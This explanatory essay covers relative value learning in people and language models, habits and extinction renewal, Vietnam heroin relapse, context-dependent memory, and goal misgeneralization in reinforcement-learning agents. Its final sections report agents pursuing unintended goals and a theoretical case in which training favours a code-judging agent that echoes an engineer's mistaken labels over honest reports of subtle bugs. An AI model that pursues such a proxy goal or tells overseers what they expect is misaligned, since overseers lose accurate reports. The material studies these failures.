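"Goal reached" is 1 if the chosen option gave the best outcome available and 0 otherwise. In a pair, this bonus makes the better symbol look good for much the same reason that range adaptation does. In a group of three, the middle option never gets the bonus, which would explain why people valued it so little.

The explanation also fits the choice between A and C in Klein's study. If the symbols' outcomes were independent, A gave a reward while its partner gave none on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of trials, and C did so on only 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%.

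Most existing data can't distinguish the goal model from range adaptation. When Molinaro and Collins compared several models on an earlier experiment with 800 people, the goal model best described 34% of them and range adaptation 19%. Among Bavard's 60 participants, range adaptation best described 52% and the goal model 45%.

They therefore designed an experiment for which the accounts make different predictions. Fifty people learned about two groups of three symbols. In each group, the symbols had average outcomes of 14, 50 and 86, and all three appeared together 20 times. The middle symbol of one group, M1, also appeared 20 times with only the low symbol, while the middle symbol of the other group, M2, also appeared 20 times with only the high one. M1 was therefore the best available option in half of its 40 appearances, and M2 in none. Range adaptation over the whole group predicts the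 same value for both, (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5, whereas the goal account predicts a higher value for M1.

When people had to choose between M1 and M2, they picked M1 76% of the time. They also rated the symbols on a scale from 0 to 100, giving M1 an average of 56 and M2 an average of 39, although the reward for both had been 50. Molinaro and Collins got the same results with a second sample of 55 people.

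Range adaptation could still explain this if people treated each pair on the screen as a separate context. M1 would then score 1 beside the low symbol, and M2 would score 0 beside the high one. To make this less likely, Molinaro and Collins kept the unavailable symbol and its outcome visible in a control experiment, and people still preferred M1. A tendency to repeat earlier choices might also favour M1, which people had more reason to choose during learning, but it would not by itself explain the difference in ratings. The results are good evidence that range adaptation isn't the whole explanation, but they don't rule out that people do some of both.

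If the goal account is right, storing each context's minimum and maximum would not be enough to recover the real values. M1 and M2 had the same minimum, maximum and average outcome, but people valued them differently.

### Relative value in language models

Large language models can use examples in a prompt to do a new task without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Hayes and colleagues used this to run a version of the human experiment on models. Eight slot machines came in four pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Each prompt contained the full record of earlier payouts. After 20 rounds of learning, the model chose between machines in every possible pairing.

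By the end of learning, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better machine of each pair nearly 99% of the time. In new pairings, it tended to choose a machine that had been the better of its original pair over one that paid $3 more but had been the worse of its original pair. When the difference in pay was larger, it usually chose the higher-paying machine. Llama-2-70B was less accurate, and its bias in this version was not statistically significant.

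The models' choices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the record included how many dollars more or less each machine had paid than its partner, both models became strongly biased. Llama-2-70B then chose a machine worth $33 over one worth $18 in only 6 of 30 runs. When asked to estimate each machine's expected payout before choosing, the models made choices that matched the absolute values almost perfectly. Asking them to rate their "feelings" about the machines had little effect.

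Every payout was in the prompt, and averaging a few numbers would have given the right answer, so forgetting the amounts can't explain the models' mistakes. The argument from limited capacity therefore doesn't easily carry over from brains to these models.

In *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) extended the test to five tasks and four models, which they ran in early 2024. Stating the comparisons raised accuracy during learning from 75% to 82% but lowered it in new pairings from 77% to 73%. The bias was significant in four of the five tasks with stated comparisons, and in two of the five with a neutral record. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy in new pairings and the strongest bias overall. In a simpler version with two pairs, it chose the machine worth $21 over the one worth $18 only once in 57 attempts.

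Chat training doesn't seem to cause the bias, since a version of Gemma-7B trained only to predict text was biased too. The researchers also tested whether activity in its last hidden layer followed the absolute or the relative values of the machines. With a neutral record, 19% of the units tracked differences in absolute value and 3% tracked differences in relative value. With stated comparisons, 2% tracked absolute differences and 72% tracked relative ones.

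Some of the bias may come from confirmation bias rather than relative coding. Outcomes that confirmed the models' existing preferences influenced their choices about three times as much as outcomes that contradicted them. A learner with this bias can keep preferring a machine that was the better of its pair even if it records every payout correctly. In one of the five tasks, a learning model that combined confirmation bias with absolute values described the choices best.

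*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that newer models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model) also stick to early choices. When two options were rewarded equally often, people split their choices about evenly. The models almost always began with the option labelled X, and many kept choosing it after early wins. The experiment used only one pair of options and didn't test them in new pairings, so it can't show whether these models learn relative values.

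Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, question whether models learn values from a prompt at all. They gave six models records of earlier attempts at a task together with the rewards. The models improved, but flipping the rewards, randomizing them or removing them made almost no difference. Rewards must have mattered in the slot machine experiment, at least for GPT-4 Turbo, because Hayes and colleagues assigned the machines' letters at random and shuffled the order in which they appeared. The model could therefore have identified the better machine only from the payouts.

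## Habits and extinction tied to the place of learning

The people who picked the wrong symbol had stored a misleading value for it. But people can also know that something is bad and still do it, because the place where they usually do it triggers the action. Psychologists call this a habit. A response that someone has unlearned in one place also often comes back in another.

### The outcome-devaluation test

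A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects a pellet and wants one, or merely because it has pressed in that box many times. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that Adams and Dickinson devised to distinguish the two. After the rat has learned to press, the experimenter takes it away from the lever and makes the pellets unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

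The test is run without pellets because otherwise the rat could learn to stop pressing by getting a pellet it disliked after each press. Without pellets, it will press less than before only if it combines what it already knows, that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are now bad. Rats do press less after moderate training, but after long training they keep pressing, which researchers take as the sign of a habit.

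Either a cached value for pressing or a link from the box to the press that involves no value would produce the same result. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people's reliance on cached values in another task did not predict how they did on a devaluation test. Cached values and these value-free links may therefore be different things, at least in people.

### Stale popcorn

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, tested whether human habits depend on place. They gave popcorn to 98 people watching film trailers in a campus cinema and to 60 watching music videos in a nearby meeting room. Some of the popcorn was an hour old and some was a week old. Participants rated the fresh popcorn 3.56 out of 7 on average and the stale popcorn 2.72. The researchers measured habit by asking participants how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

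The table shows how much less people ate of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, in percentage points of a box. Weak and strong habits are one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Habit | Cinema | Meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 |

Neal and colleagues report that, in the cinema, people with strong habits ate about 63% of the box whether the popcorn was fresh or stale, with no statistically significant difference between the two. In the meeting room, they ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. They disliked the stale popcorn as much as anyone else, so their value representation was up to date but had little effect on how much they ate in the cinema.

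The evidence is limited. A 10-point difference may be real even if a study of this size can't confirm it, and the overall pattern in the table only just reached significance (p = 0.043). The researchers also didn't assign people to the two places at random. They recruited one group just before a film and the other through flyers, though the two groups were similarly hungry and liked the popcorn about equally.

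In a second experiment, 89 people ate popcorn in the cinema from a box with a handle that kept one hand occupied. People with strong habits ate as much stale popcorn as fresh when they used their usual hand. With the other hand they ate about 13 points less of the stale popcorn, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The habit seems to depend on the usual movement as well as the usual place. Neal and colleagues don't know which features of the cinema triggered the habit, but it can't have been the popcorn box, which was the same in the meeting room.

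### Five attempts to train a habit

Frequent popcorn eaters may differ from other people in more than their habits. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding which people or which responses get more practice. De Wit and colleagues tried this five times.

| Task | People | Less practice | More practice | How an outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 | Experimenters disconnected one wrist |
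| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 | Experimenters removed one earphone |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 | Some coins now cost points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 | People ate as much of one snack as they wanted |

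In all five experiments, people cut back on responses whose outcome had lost its value, and extra practice made no reliable difference. In the shock experiment, they pressed 74% less for the disconnected wrist and 2% less for the other. The two snack experiments tried to repeat a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, which was then the only one to report that longer training produces habits in people.

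The last three experiments give moderate evidence that practice had no effect. The shock experiment gives only weak evidence of this, and the noise experiment slightly favored an effect, although the group with the most practice did no worse than the group with the least. People also still responded somewhat for the devalued outcomes, especially the snacks, so they may have had habits whose strength the extra practice didn't change.

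Three days is also a short time in which to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254. Healthy people may also override a habit when they are concentrating on a simple task, in which case the test would miss it. The failures count against the idea that a few days of key-pressing reliably creates a habit, but they are little evidence about a habit built up over years of going to the cinema.

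Two later methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a mobile game and found that people who trained longer responded less to devaluation, though the more engaged players tended to stay flexible. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responding within about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude around half the participants in one experiment and 30% in the next. Nobody has checked whether that task predicts habits outside the laboratory.

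### Extinction and renewal

*There Is More Than One Kind of Extinction Learning* gives the example of a rat that has learned to run down an alley for food and gradually stops running once the food is gone. Psychologists call this extinction, and use the same word when a warning signal stops causing fear because nothing bad follows it any more. A change of place can bring the response back, an effect called renewal, which suggests that the animal has not lost what it learned.

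The simplest design, called ABA after the places it uses, has three steps:

1. In box A, a tone sounds and a shock follows, until the rat is afraid of the tone.
2. In box B, the tone sounds without the shock, until the fear fades.
3. Back in box A, the tone sounds without the shock, and the fear returns.

According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, the boxes may differ in their floors, walls, smells and lighting. A control group goes through all three steps in one box to measure how much fear returns without a change of place. In the ABC design, the final test takes place in a third box, C. Fear returns there too, although the rat has never had a shock in C, so leaving the place of extinction is evidently enough to bring fear back.

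Mark Bouton explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that extinction leaves the original learning intact and adds an inhibition specific to the place. After extinction, the tone has signaled both shock and no shock, so the rat uses the place to tell which to expect. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* supports the view that the original learning survives. When lever pressing returned in the training box, it partly followed the spatial pattern from training instead of being random.

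A simple sum shows how this could work:

fear = e × E − i × I,

where E is the strength of the original learning and I is the strength of the extinction. The numbers e and i are the shares of each that carry over to the present place, and each is 1 in the place where that learning happened. Let E be 10, and let extinction continue until fear reaches zero. The table gives the fear at the final test for two sets of shares in a new place. In the AAB design, the rat learns and extinguishes in A and the test is in B.

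| Design | Both carry over by half | Original 0.9, extinction 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ABA | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| ABC | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| AAB | 0 | 4 |

In the first column, for instance, the original learning has a strength of only 5 in B, so extinction stops when I reaches 5. Back in A, the fear is 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Some fear returns in ABA and ABC even though extinction depends on place no more than the original learning does. On this simple account, only AAB shows whether extinction carries over less well than the original learning.

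The results for AAB are mixed. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* reports on a group of 12 rats that had learned to go to a port when a signal predicted a reward. After extinction in the training box, they responded less in a new box, whereas renewal would have made them respond more. But Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025), in *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, found AAB renewal in college students who had learned which cues predicted which outcomes. Extinction therefore often depends more on its place than the original learning does, but perhaps not for every species and task.

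### Treating fears and addictions

Exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear without harm, relies on extinction, as Plas, Tuna and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural circuits for the adaptive regulation of fear and extinction memory*. Someone who became afraid of dogs in a park and lost the fear in a clinic has gone through the first two steps of the ABA design, and their next walk in the park is the third. Exposure therapy is less effective after a change of context.

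Renewal is common outside the laboratory but doesn't always happen. *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* followed 98 people in treatment for problem behaviour. The behaviour returned after about 25% of changes in the setting, the task or the person working with them (40% by a looser criterion). Earlier studies with similar methods found rates of 24% to 42%. *The Need to Distinguish between “Lapse” and “Relapse”* notes that these returns are usually temporary and that continuing the treatment can reverse them, so a bad day at home doesn't necessarily mean the treatment has failed.

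The obvious remedy is to repeat the exposure in the places where the patient will need its effect. When that isn't practical, the patient might bring along something from the treatment. Students in a study by Gámez and colleagues showed less renewal when the test included a stimulus that had accompanied extinction. The students were predicting outcomes in an experiment, which is much less demanding than facing a phobia, so this result is only a hint of what might help patients.

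Cue exposure treatment applies the same idea to addiction, by presenting things associated with a drug but not the drug itself. *Minding the Gap* points out that responses to drug cues spread easily to new places, while their extinction tends not to. Also, most of the animal studies behind the treatment extinguished the action that produced the drug, whereas patients only see the cues. At the time of writing, only two studies had extinguished responses to the cues alone, which may partly explain why success in animals hasn't carried over to patients.

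### Heroin in Vietnam and at home

Neal and colleagues note that people who move house often lose old habits because the new surroundings lack the cues for them. The return of American soldiers from Vietnam tested this on a much larger scale. In 1971, President Nixon feared that large numbers of soldiers addicted to heroin were about to come home, and his adviser on drugs commissioned the researcher Lee Robins to study what happened to them. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reviews her findings.

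Robins took a random sample of 450 enlisted men who had returned in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates that month. Her team interviewed 95% of them 8 to 12 months later and got urine samples from 92%. In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam and about 20% had had opiate withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. Since their return, 10% had used heroin, 2% had used it more than once a week for over a month, and just under 1% had become addicted again. At a follow-up three years after their service, 2% were addicted and 5% had been at some point.

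These are percentages of all the men, including those who never used heroin. If 20% were addicted in Vietnam and 1% became addicted again in the first year, about 5% of the addicted men relapsed. More than 90% of addicts treated in the United States used heroin again within a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people can use heroin again without becoming addicted again, and people in treatment are probably worse off than most users.

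The contrast is still what we would expect if places trigger drug use. Patients in the United States usually leave the clinic for the neighbourhood where they used to take heroin, as in the ABA design, whereas the soldiers never went back to Vietnam. But much else changed when they came home:

- **Price and purity.** Heroin in Vietnam was about 90% pure and cost $6 a day. A street bag in the United States cost $20 and was about 10% pure.
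- **Method.** Only 9% of the users in Vietnam had injected. At American prices, injecting was the most efficient way to take heroin, and many men disliked the idea.
- **Other people.** Veterans said that they stayed away from heroin partly because family and friends strongly disapproved, and because they feared arrest, addiction and damage to their health.
- **Alcohol.** The army had restricted drinking. Three years after their return, more than a third of the veterans had serious alcohol problems, especially those who had used heroin, so some had probably swapped one drug for another.

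Most of the men had also used heroin for less than a year and less than daily, so their addictions may have been easier to give up. Points, a site on the history of drugs, credits their recovery to early treatment, including methadone and support from other veterans. But Hall and Weier report that very few of the re-addicted men sought treatment, and that those who sought it relapsed about as often as other treated addicts.

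Other drugs are a problem for the explanation based on place, because veterans used cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at about the same rates after leaving Vietnam as they had there. Some had taken such drugs before the war, so home may have had its own cues for them. A simpler explanation for the continued use of cannabis is that it was easy to get at home and much more socially acceptable than heroin. Robins's study shows that heroin addiction can end when a person's circumstances change, but it doesn't show how much of the change was due to leaving the place.

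### Word lists underwater

Renewal might be part of a more general tendency to remember things better where we learned them. Textbooks usually cite a 1975 experiment by Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley, in which 16 divers heard lists of words on land or underwater and recalled them in either place. The divers remembered far more when the two places matched.

In *The Godden and Baddeley (1975) experiment on context-dependent memory*, Murre (2021) repeated the experiment with another 16 divers. Each heard four lists of 36 words, one for each combination of learning and recall place, and wrote down what they remembered four minutes after each list. Divers did not remember more when they learned and recalled words in the same place. They recalled words learned on land about equally well in both places, and words learned underwater better on land. After a reader found a mistake in the statistics,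 Murre's *Addendum* (2022) reported that the effect of the learning place did depend on the recall place (p = 0.017), but the pattern still differed from Godden and Baddeley's.

The conditions differed. The original divers were tested over four days, about 7 metres down in cold open water off Scotland. Murre's divers completed the experiment in about an hour and a half, in a heated pool 1.8 metres deep, while a television crew filmed them. The pool differed less from dry land than the open water did, and the four lists, learned in quick succession, may have interfered with one another.

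Murre estimates the original effect at more than 2.7 standard deviations, large enough that a study of 16 divers would almost certainly detect it. Other free recall experiments often find an effect of around 0.25 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a random person tested where they learned the material would do better than a random person tested elsewhere only about 57% of the time, and a study of 16 people could easily miss it. The replication therefore casts more doubt on the size of the textbook result than on the existence of any effect.

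The effect of place on recall may also depend on whether the material is relevant to the place. In *Context-dependent memory effects in two immersive virtual reality environments*, Shin, Masís-Obando and colleagues (2020) had people study items in a simulated underwater world or on a simulated Mars. People recalled more items in the world where they had studied them, and the advantage was larger for items that had seemed relevant to that world when they first saw them.

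## When several goals fit the same training

The people who kept eating stale popcorn knew they disliked it, so their habit conflicted with their values. An artificial agent can fail differently, by learning to pursue a goal that nobody intended even when every reward it received in training was correct.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a point for each parcel it brings to Anna, who always sits in room 12. The robot would make the same trips and earn every point whether its goal was "bring parcels to Anna" or "bring parcels to room 12", so the rewards can't determine which goal it learns. The two goals lead to different trips only when Anna moves to room 15. More training with Anna in room 12 would not help, just as the self-driving car could not learn from more ordinary traffic whether to follow the light or its neighbour. The goal the robot learns depends on what its learning algorithm picks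 up most easily, which researchers call its inductive bias.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For example, a robot in a new building might navigate well but deliver every parcel to room 12, which is empty. If it crashed into walls instead, it would have lost the ability to navigate.

### Coins, cheese and keys

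*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments designed to show this. The experiments used adapted games from Procgen, a collection of video games that generates new levels so that agents can't memorise them. The agents typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin always lay against the wall at the right end. When researchers put it in random places, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

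An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on position. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training had never specified that shape mattered, so this choice was a failure only if the designers cared about shape.

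An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one in training. In one game, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still tended to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had. It behaved as if it had a cached value for keys that was right only while keys were scarce.

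It is hard to say exactly what goal such an agent has. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right, so Langosco and colleagues tested it with an end wall that it could walk through. It walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates values, gave the highest value to the position just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy and the value representation had therefore generalised differently, and neither depended much on the coin. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall.

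Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to distinguish an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost its skill. Their method estimates whether a path was produced by an agent seeking some goal or by a simple device responding to whatever lay in front of it. On a small grid, it gave a 99.99% probability that paths leading reliably to the goal's old position came from a goal-seeking agent, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. However, the researchers generated these paths with simple rules rather than by training agents, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments.

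### A misleading partner

Because Langosco's team built their games to produce the failure, the results don't show how often it happens by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that nobody had designed. An agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It got a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it could observe its past rewards. In training, it sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order but could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

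The researchers then gave the agent a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the partner, collected repeated penalties and scored far worse than a policy of moving at random. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this game, so an incompetent agent would have scored higher. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck.

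The agent could observe the penalties, so it had all the information it needed to stop following its partner. But no partner in training had ever been wrong, so the agent never had a reason to abandon one. Its training also included a separate task, predicting the partner's position, which may have made following especially easy to learn.

### Training on one goal after another

Developers often train a system in several stages with different objectives. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how each stage affects what an agent pursues later. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal, others on one goal and then a second, with 3 million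 steps per stage. The researchers then tested each of the 298 agents on 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

Each agent chose fairly consistently between pairs of unfamiliar objects, even though it had not been trained to prefer either one. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and used the earlier model of noisy choice, in which an agent picks the higher-scoring object more reliably when the gap between the scores is larger. When they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

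Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. In Langosco's maze, however, the agent favoured colour over shape. The two experiments used different networks and objects, so neither result supports a general rule about which feature an agent will rely on.

Goals from the first stage lasted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The first stage also interfered with the second when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

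Brown and Young explain this with a model similar to one from animal conditioning, in which an animal learns only from outcomes it did not expect. In the simplest version, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises both values equally until their sum reaches a fixed level, which we can set at 1.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
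| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally, so each gains 0.25. This agent would choose a green diamond over a green cross, even though it trained on crosses last.

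The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. Excluding near-ties, it predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage. When episodes in which an agent reached neither object were also excluded, the figures were 79% and 72%. A version that included both goals but ignored their order reached 87.1%, so order mattered little overall, though it strongly affected some pairs of goals.

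These percentages come from the data used to fit the model, but its average error was hardly larger for agents left out of the fitting. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the two-stage agents better than the alternatives did. Still, all the agents had the same type of network and moved through the same kind of maze, and each training sequence was run only once. Adding up feature values also suits objects made up of a colour and a shape better than it would suit most goals people care about.

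### A formal definition of ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define exactly when training leaves a goal undetermined. Let S be the set of conditions available in training, U the intended goal and Ũ some other goal, each written as a function that scores outcomes. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

best policies for U under σ = best policies for Ũ under σ, for every condition σ in S.

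For the delivery robot, S contains only days when Anna sits in room 12. Adding a day when she sits in room 15 removes the ambiguity between "Anna" and "room 12", but not between "Anna" and "whoever wears Anna's badge".

Suppose that a training method may produce any agent that does as well as possible under the conditions in S, and that the best policies for Ũ do very badly according to U under some other condition. Friedl and colleagues prove that the method may then produce an agent that pursues Ũ under that condition. This follows almost directly from the definition, but it becomes more interesting when they apply it to getting an AI system to report honestly on things its developers can't check.

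One example from Friedl and colleagues is an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. If every label in training is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward, but the two goals differ for bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. They prove that a training method based only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent here if the method treats all equally capable agents alike.

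If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the result is worse. Suppose 3% of the training examples contain a kind of bug that the engineer always misses. An agent that reports these bugs agrees with the labels 97% of the time, and one that predicts the engineer's labels agrees 100% of the time, so training for reward favours the second.

The impossibility result assumes that the method treats all capable agents alike. Real learning algorithms don't, as the preference for crosses in Brown and Young's mazes shows. A helpful inductive bias could make honest agents more likely, and developers might also inspect a network's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. The theorem shows that perfect training scores don't guarantee the intended goal, but it doesn't estimate how often training will produce a different one.

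### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The same ambiguity arises when a machine watches a person and tries to work out what they want. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it goes from behaviour back to a reward function. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a user called Alice. Her true score for a flight is

−1 × cost − 5 × stops − 3 if it flies at night.

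The assistant has inferred this score instead:

+1 × cost − 5 × stops + 2 if it flies at night.

The first three flights below were the options in one of Alice's past choices. The last two are from a new choice, added here to show the difference.

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | True score | Inferred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, chosen | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
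| Past | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |

Both scores fit both of Alice's past choices in the example. Each time, she took the only non-stop flight, so her choices revealed little about how she felt about price or night flights. For the new pair of flights, the assistant books the night flight at twice the cost.

An inferred reward can also fail when the dynamics change, even if the person's preferences and the possible outcomes stay the same. Suppose button a leads to X, which is worth 1 to someone, and button b leads to Y, which is worth 0. They press a. An observer might infer a reward of 0 for pressing a and −1 for pressing b, which explains the choice as well as the person's actual values do. Then someone swaps the wires, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X.

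| | Value of a | Value of b | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, original wiring | 1 | 0 | a |
| Inferred reward, original wiring | 0 | −1 | a |
| True reward, swapped wiring | 0 | 1 | b |
| Inferred reward, swapped wiring | 0 | −1 | a |

The inferred numbers measure how much worse each action was than the best one under the old wiring. In the earlier notation, they equal Q(s,a) − V(s), which is 1 − 1 = 0 for a and 0 − 1 = −1 for b. They therefore depend on the old dynamics, much as the robot's cached value of 9 depended on the old success rate.

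If the observer sees the person press b after the swap, it can reject the inferred reward. But further observation can't remove every ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh (2016), who distinguish two kinds. Some reward functions recommend the same actions everywhere, for instance when one is twice the other, so the observer can't tell them apart from behaviour, and confusing them does no harm. Others recommend different actions in situations the observer hasn't seen yet, so it can tell them apart by watching what the person does there.

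### Which changes to a reward are harmless

Designers often guide a learner by adding small bonuses to its reward, a practice called shaping. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching its charger, and a designer adds 1 point for every step towards it. The robot could now earn more by stepping back and forth forever than by reaching the charger.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a rule for avoiding this. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

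F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. For the robot, let γ be 1 and let the potential be minus the number of steps to the charger. A step towards the charger then earns 1 and a step away costs 1, so pacing back and forth earns nothing.

To see why this works in general, add up the discounted bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

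Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The last one has to be zero, or discounting has to shrink it to nothing. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best under any dynamics. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any bonus on transitions that doesn't have this form changes the best policy for some choice of dynamics and rewards.

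The inferred reward for the buttons is a shaped version of the true one. If the starting state has a potential of 1 and both outcomes have a potential of 0, reaching X earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and reaching Y earns 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An observer who stored these numbers for X and Y would still choose correctly after the swap, but one who stored them for the buttons would not, because the numbers would reflect where each button led before the swap.

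This suggests making the inferred reward depend only on states. Justin Fu and colleagues gave conditions in 2017 under which such a reward transfers to new dynamics. The argument starts from behaviour that reveals how strongly a person prefers each action, which can be enough to determine the reward up to shaping. Knowing only the person's best action leaves far more possibilities open. Suppose the true reward r and the inferred reward g both depend only on the state, and each action has a certain result. Then

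g(s) = r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every state s′ that can follow s. Only one term contains s′, so all the states that can follow s must have the same potential.

If two states can follow the same state, call them linked. When chains of such links connect all the states, the potential has the same value c everywhere, and

g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c.

The two rewards then differ only by a constant. This difference doesn't affect the agent's choices as long as the agent can't change how long the task lasts, so g remains correct when the dynamics change. If the agent can always stay where it is, each state is linked to the states that follow it, which makes the condition easier to meet.

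But people sometimes care about actions as well as states. Someone may avoid button b because it is hard to press, whatever it leads to. A reward that depends only on X and Y can't represent this, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the person dislikes the outcome.

### Whether more varied training solves the problem

Some of the evidence supports the objection that these agents failed because their training was narrow, and that more variety would fix the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the CoinRun agent became much better at going to the coin. The incentive to do so was small, since an agent that always ran right would lose only 1% of its total reward if it missed half of the moved coins.

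Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm. Agents whose training coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins throughout the level. In another game, agents collected apples for points and picked up shields to protect themselves from monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes rarely saw a world without monsters. In longer episodes, they kept collecting shields after most monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes.

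However, the original CoinRun agent had already trained on 100,000 different levels. Their variety in other respects did not make up for the coin always being at the end of the level. The cheese experiment also shows that an agent can keep relying on a cue after it has become imperfect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent continued to use location until the region was quite large. Perhaps the agent lost little time by heading for the corner first, since the cheese was usually nearby.

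Designers therefore have to anticipate what might change. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, always in restaurants. Its training would have included no pandemic, so the goals "meet where Alice prefers" and "meet in a restaurant" would both have fit it.

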